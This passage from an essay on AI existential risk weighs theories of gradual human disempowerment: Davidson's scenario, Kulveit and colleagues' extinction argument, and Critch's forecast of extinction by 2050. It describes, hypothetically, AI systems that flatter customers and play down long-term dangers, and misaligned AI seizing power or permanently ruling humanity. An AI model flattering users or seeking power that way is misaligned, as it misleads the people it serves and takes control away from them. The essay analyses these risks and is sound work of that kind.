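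Davidson's strongest version of the theory has about 20 leading AI companies, hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models, and several rival power blocs instead of that small group. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term dangers. People who use AI more recklessly get ahead and come to believe that AI deserves a growing share of the world's resources. Those who want honest advice can still buy it, but they are a shrinking minority. Davidson found this version more convincing than he had expected.

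He still questions whether it could last, because it requires AI that is loyal enough not to seize power but not loyal enough to protect people. Millions of AI systems would be working on that problem for years, and he expects them either to solve it or to be so badly misaligned that the danger becomes an ordinary takeover. This is a good objection if people want the problem solved, but in his own scenario many customers would rather not hear about it.

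### Whether it belongs in an extinction estimate

Many people would consider disempowerment without deaths far less bad than extinction. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a conversation with an employee of a big AI lab who expected AI to rule humanity permanently. He didn't want this outcome, but he called it "still much better" than what he feared most, that everyone might die. Davidson adds that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI truly served people, since humans are often selfish and incompetent.

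Permanent disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe, so it belongs in a p(doom) that covers all such outcomes. An extinction estimate should include it only in futures where it leads to human extinction.

Kulveit and colleagues consider extinction plausible because people without influence couldn't protect the resources they need to live. Chin models the start of this process as a short chain in which widespread use of AI displaces workers, who then can't afford to survive, but the model doesn't account for others who might still feed them.

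Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the classification of extinction scenarios discussed earlier, has given this route an unusually high probability. In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he gave a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes the Earth to AI in a way that ends in extinction, through pollution, resource depletion, war or all three. He assigned 40 of those 50 percentage points to the years 2030 to 2040, with the last survivors dying between 2040 and 2050. By comparison, LEAP's median expert gave a 5% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, assuming rapid progress.

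For Critch to be right, machines would have to sustain an economy without people by about 2040, resistance would have to fail, and the pollution or war would have to reach the remote communities that RAND expected to survive. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to take the first two conditions seriously, but say very little about how the last survivors would die.
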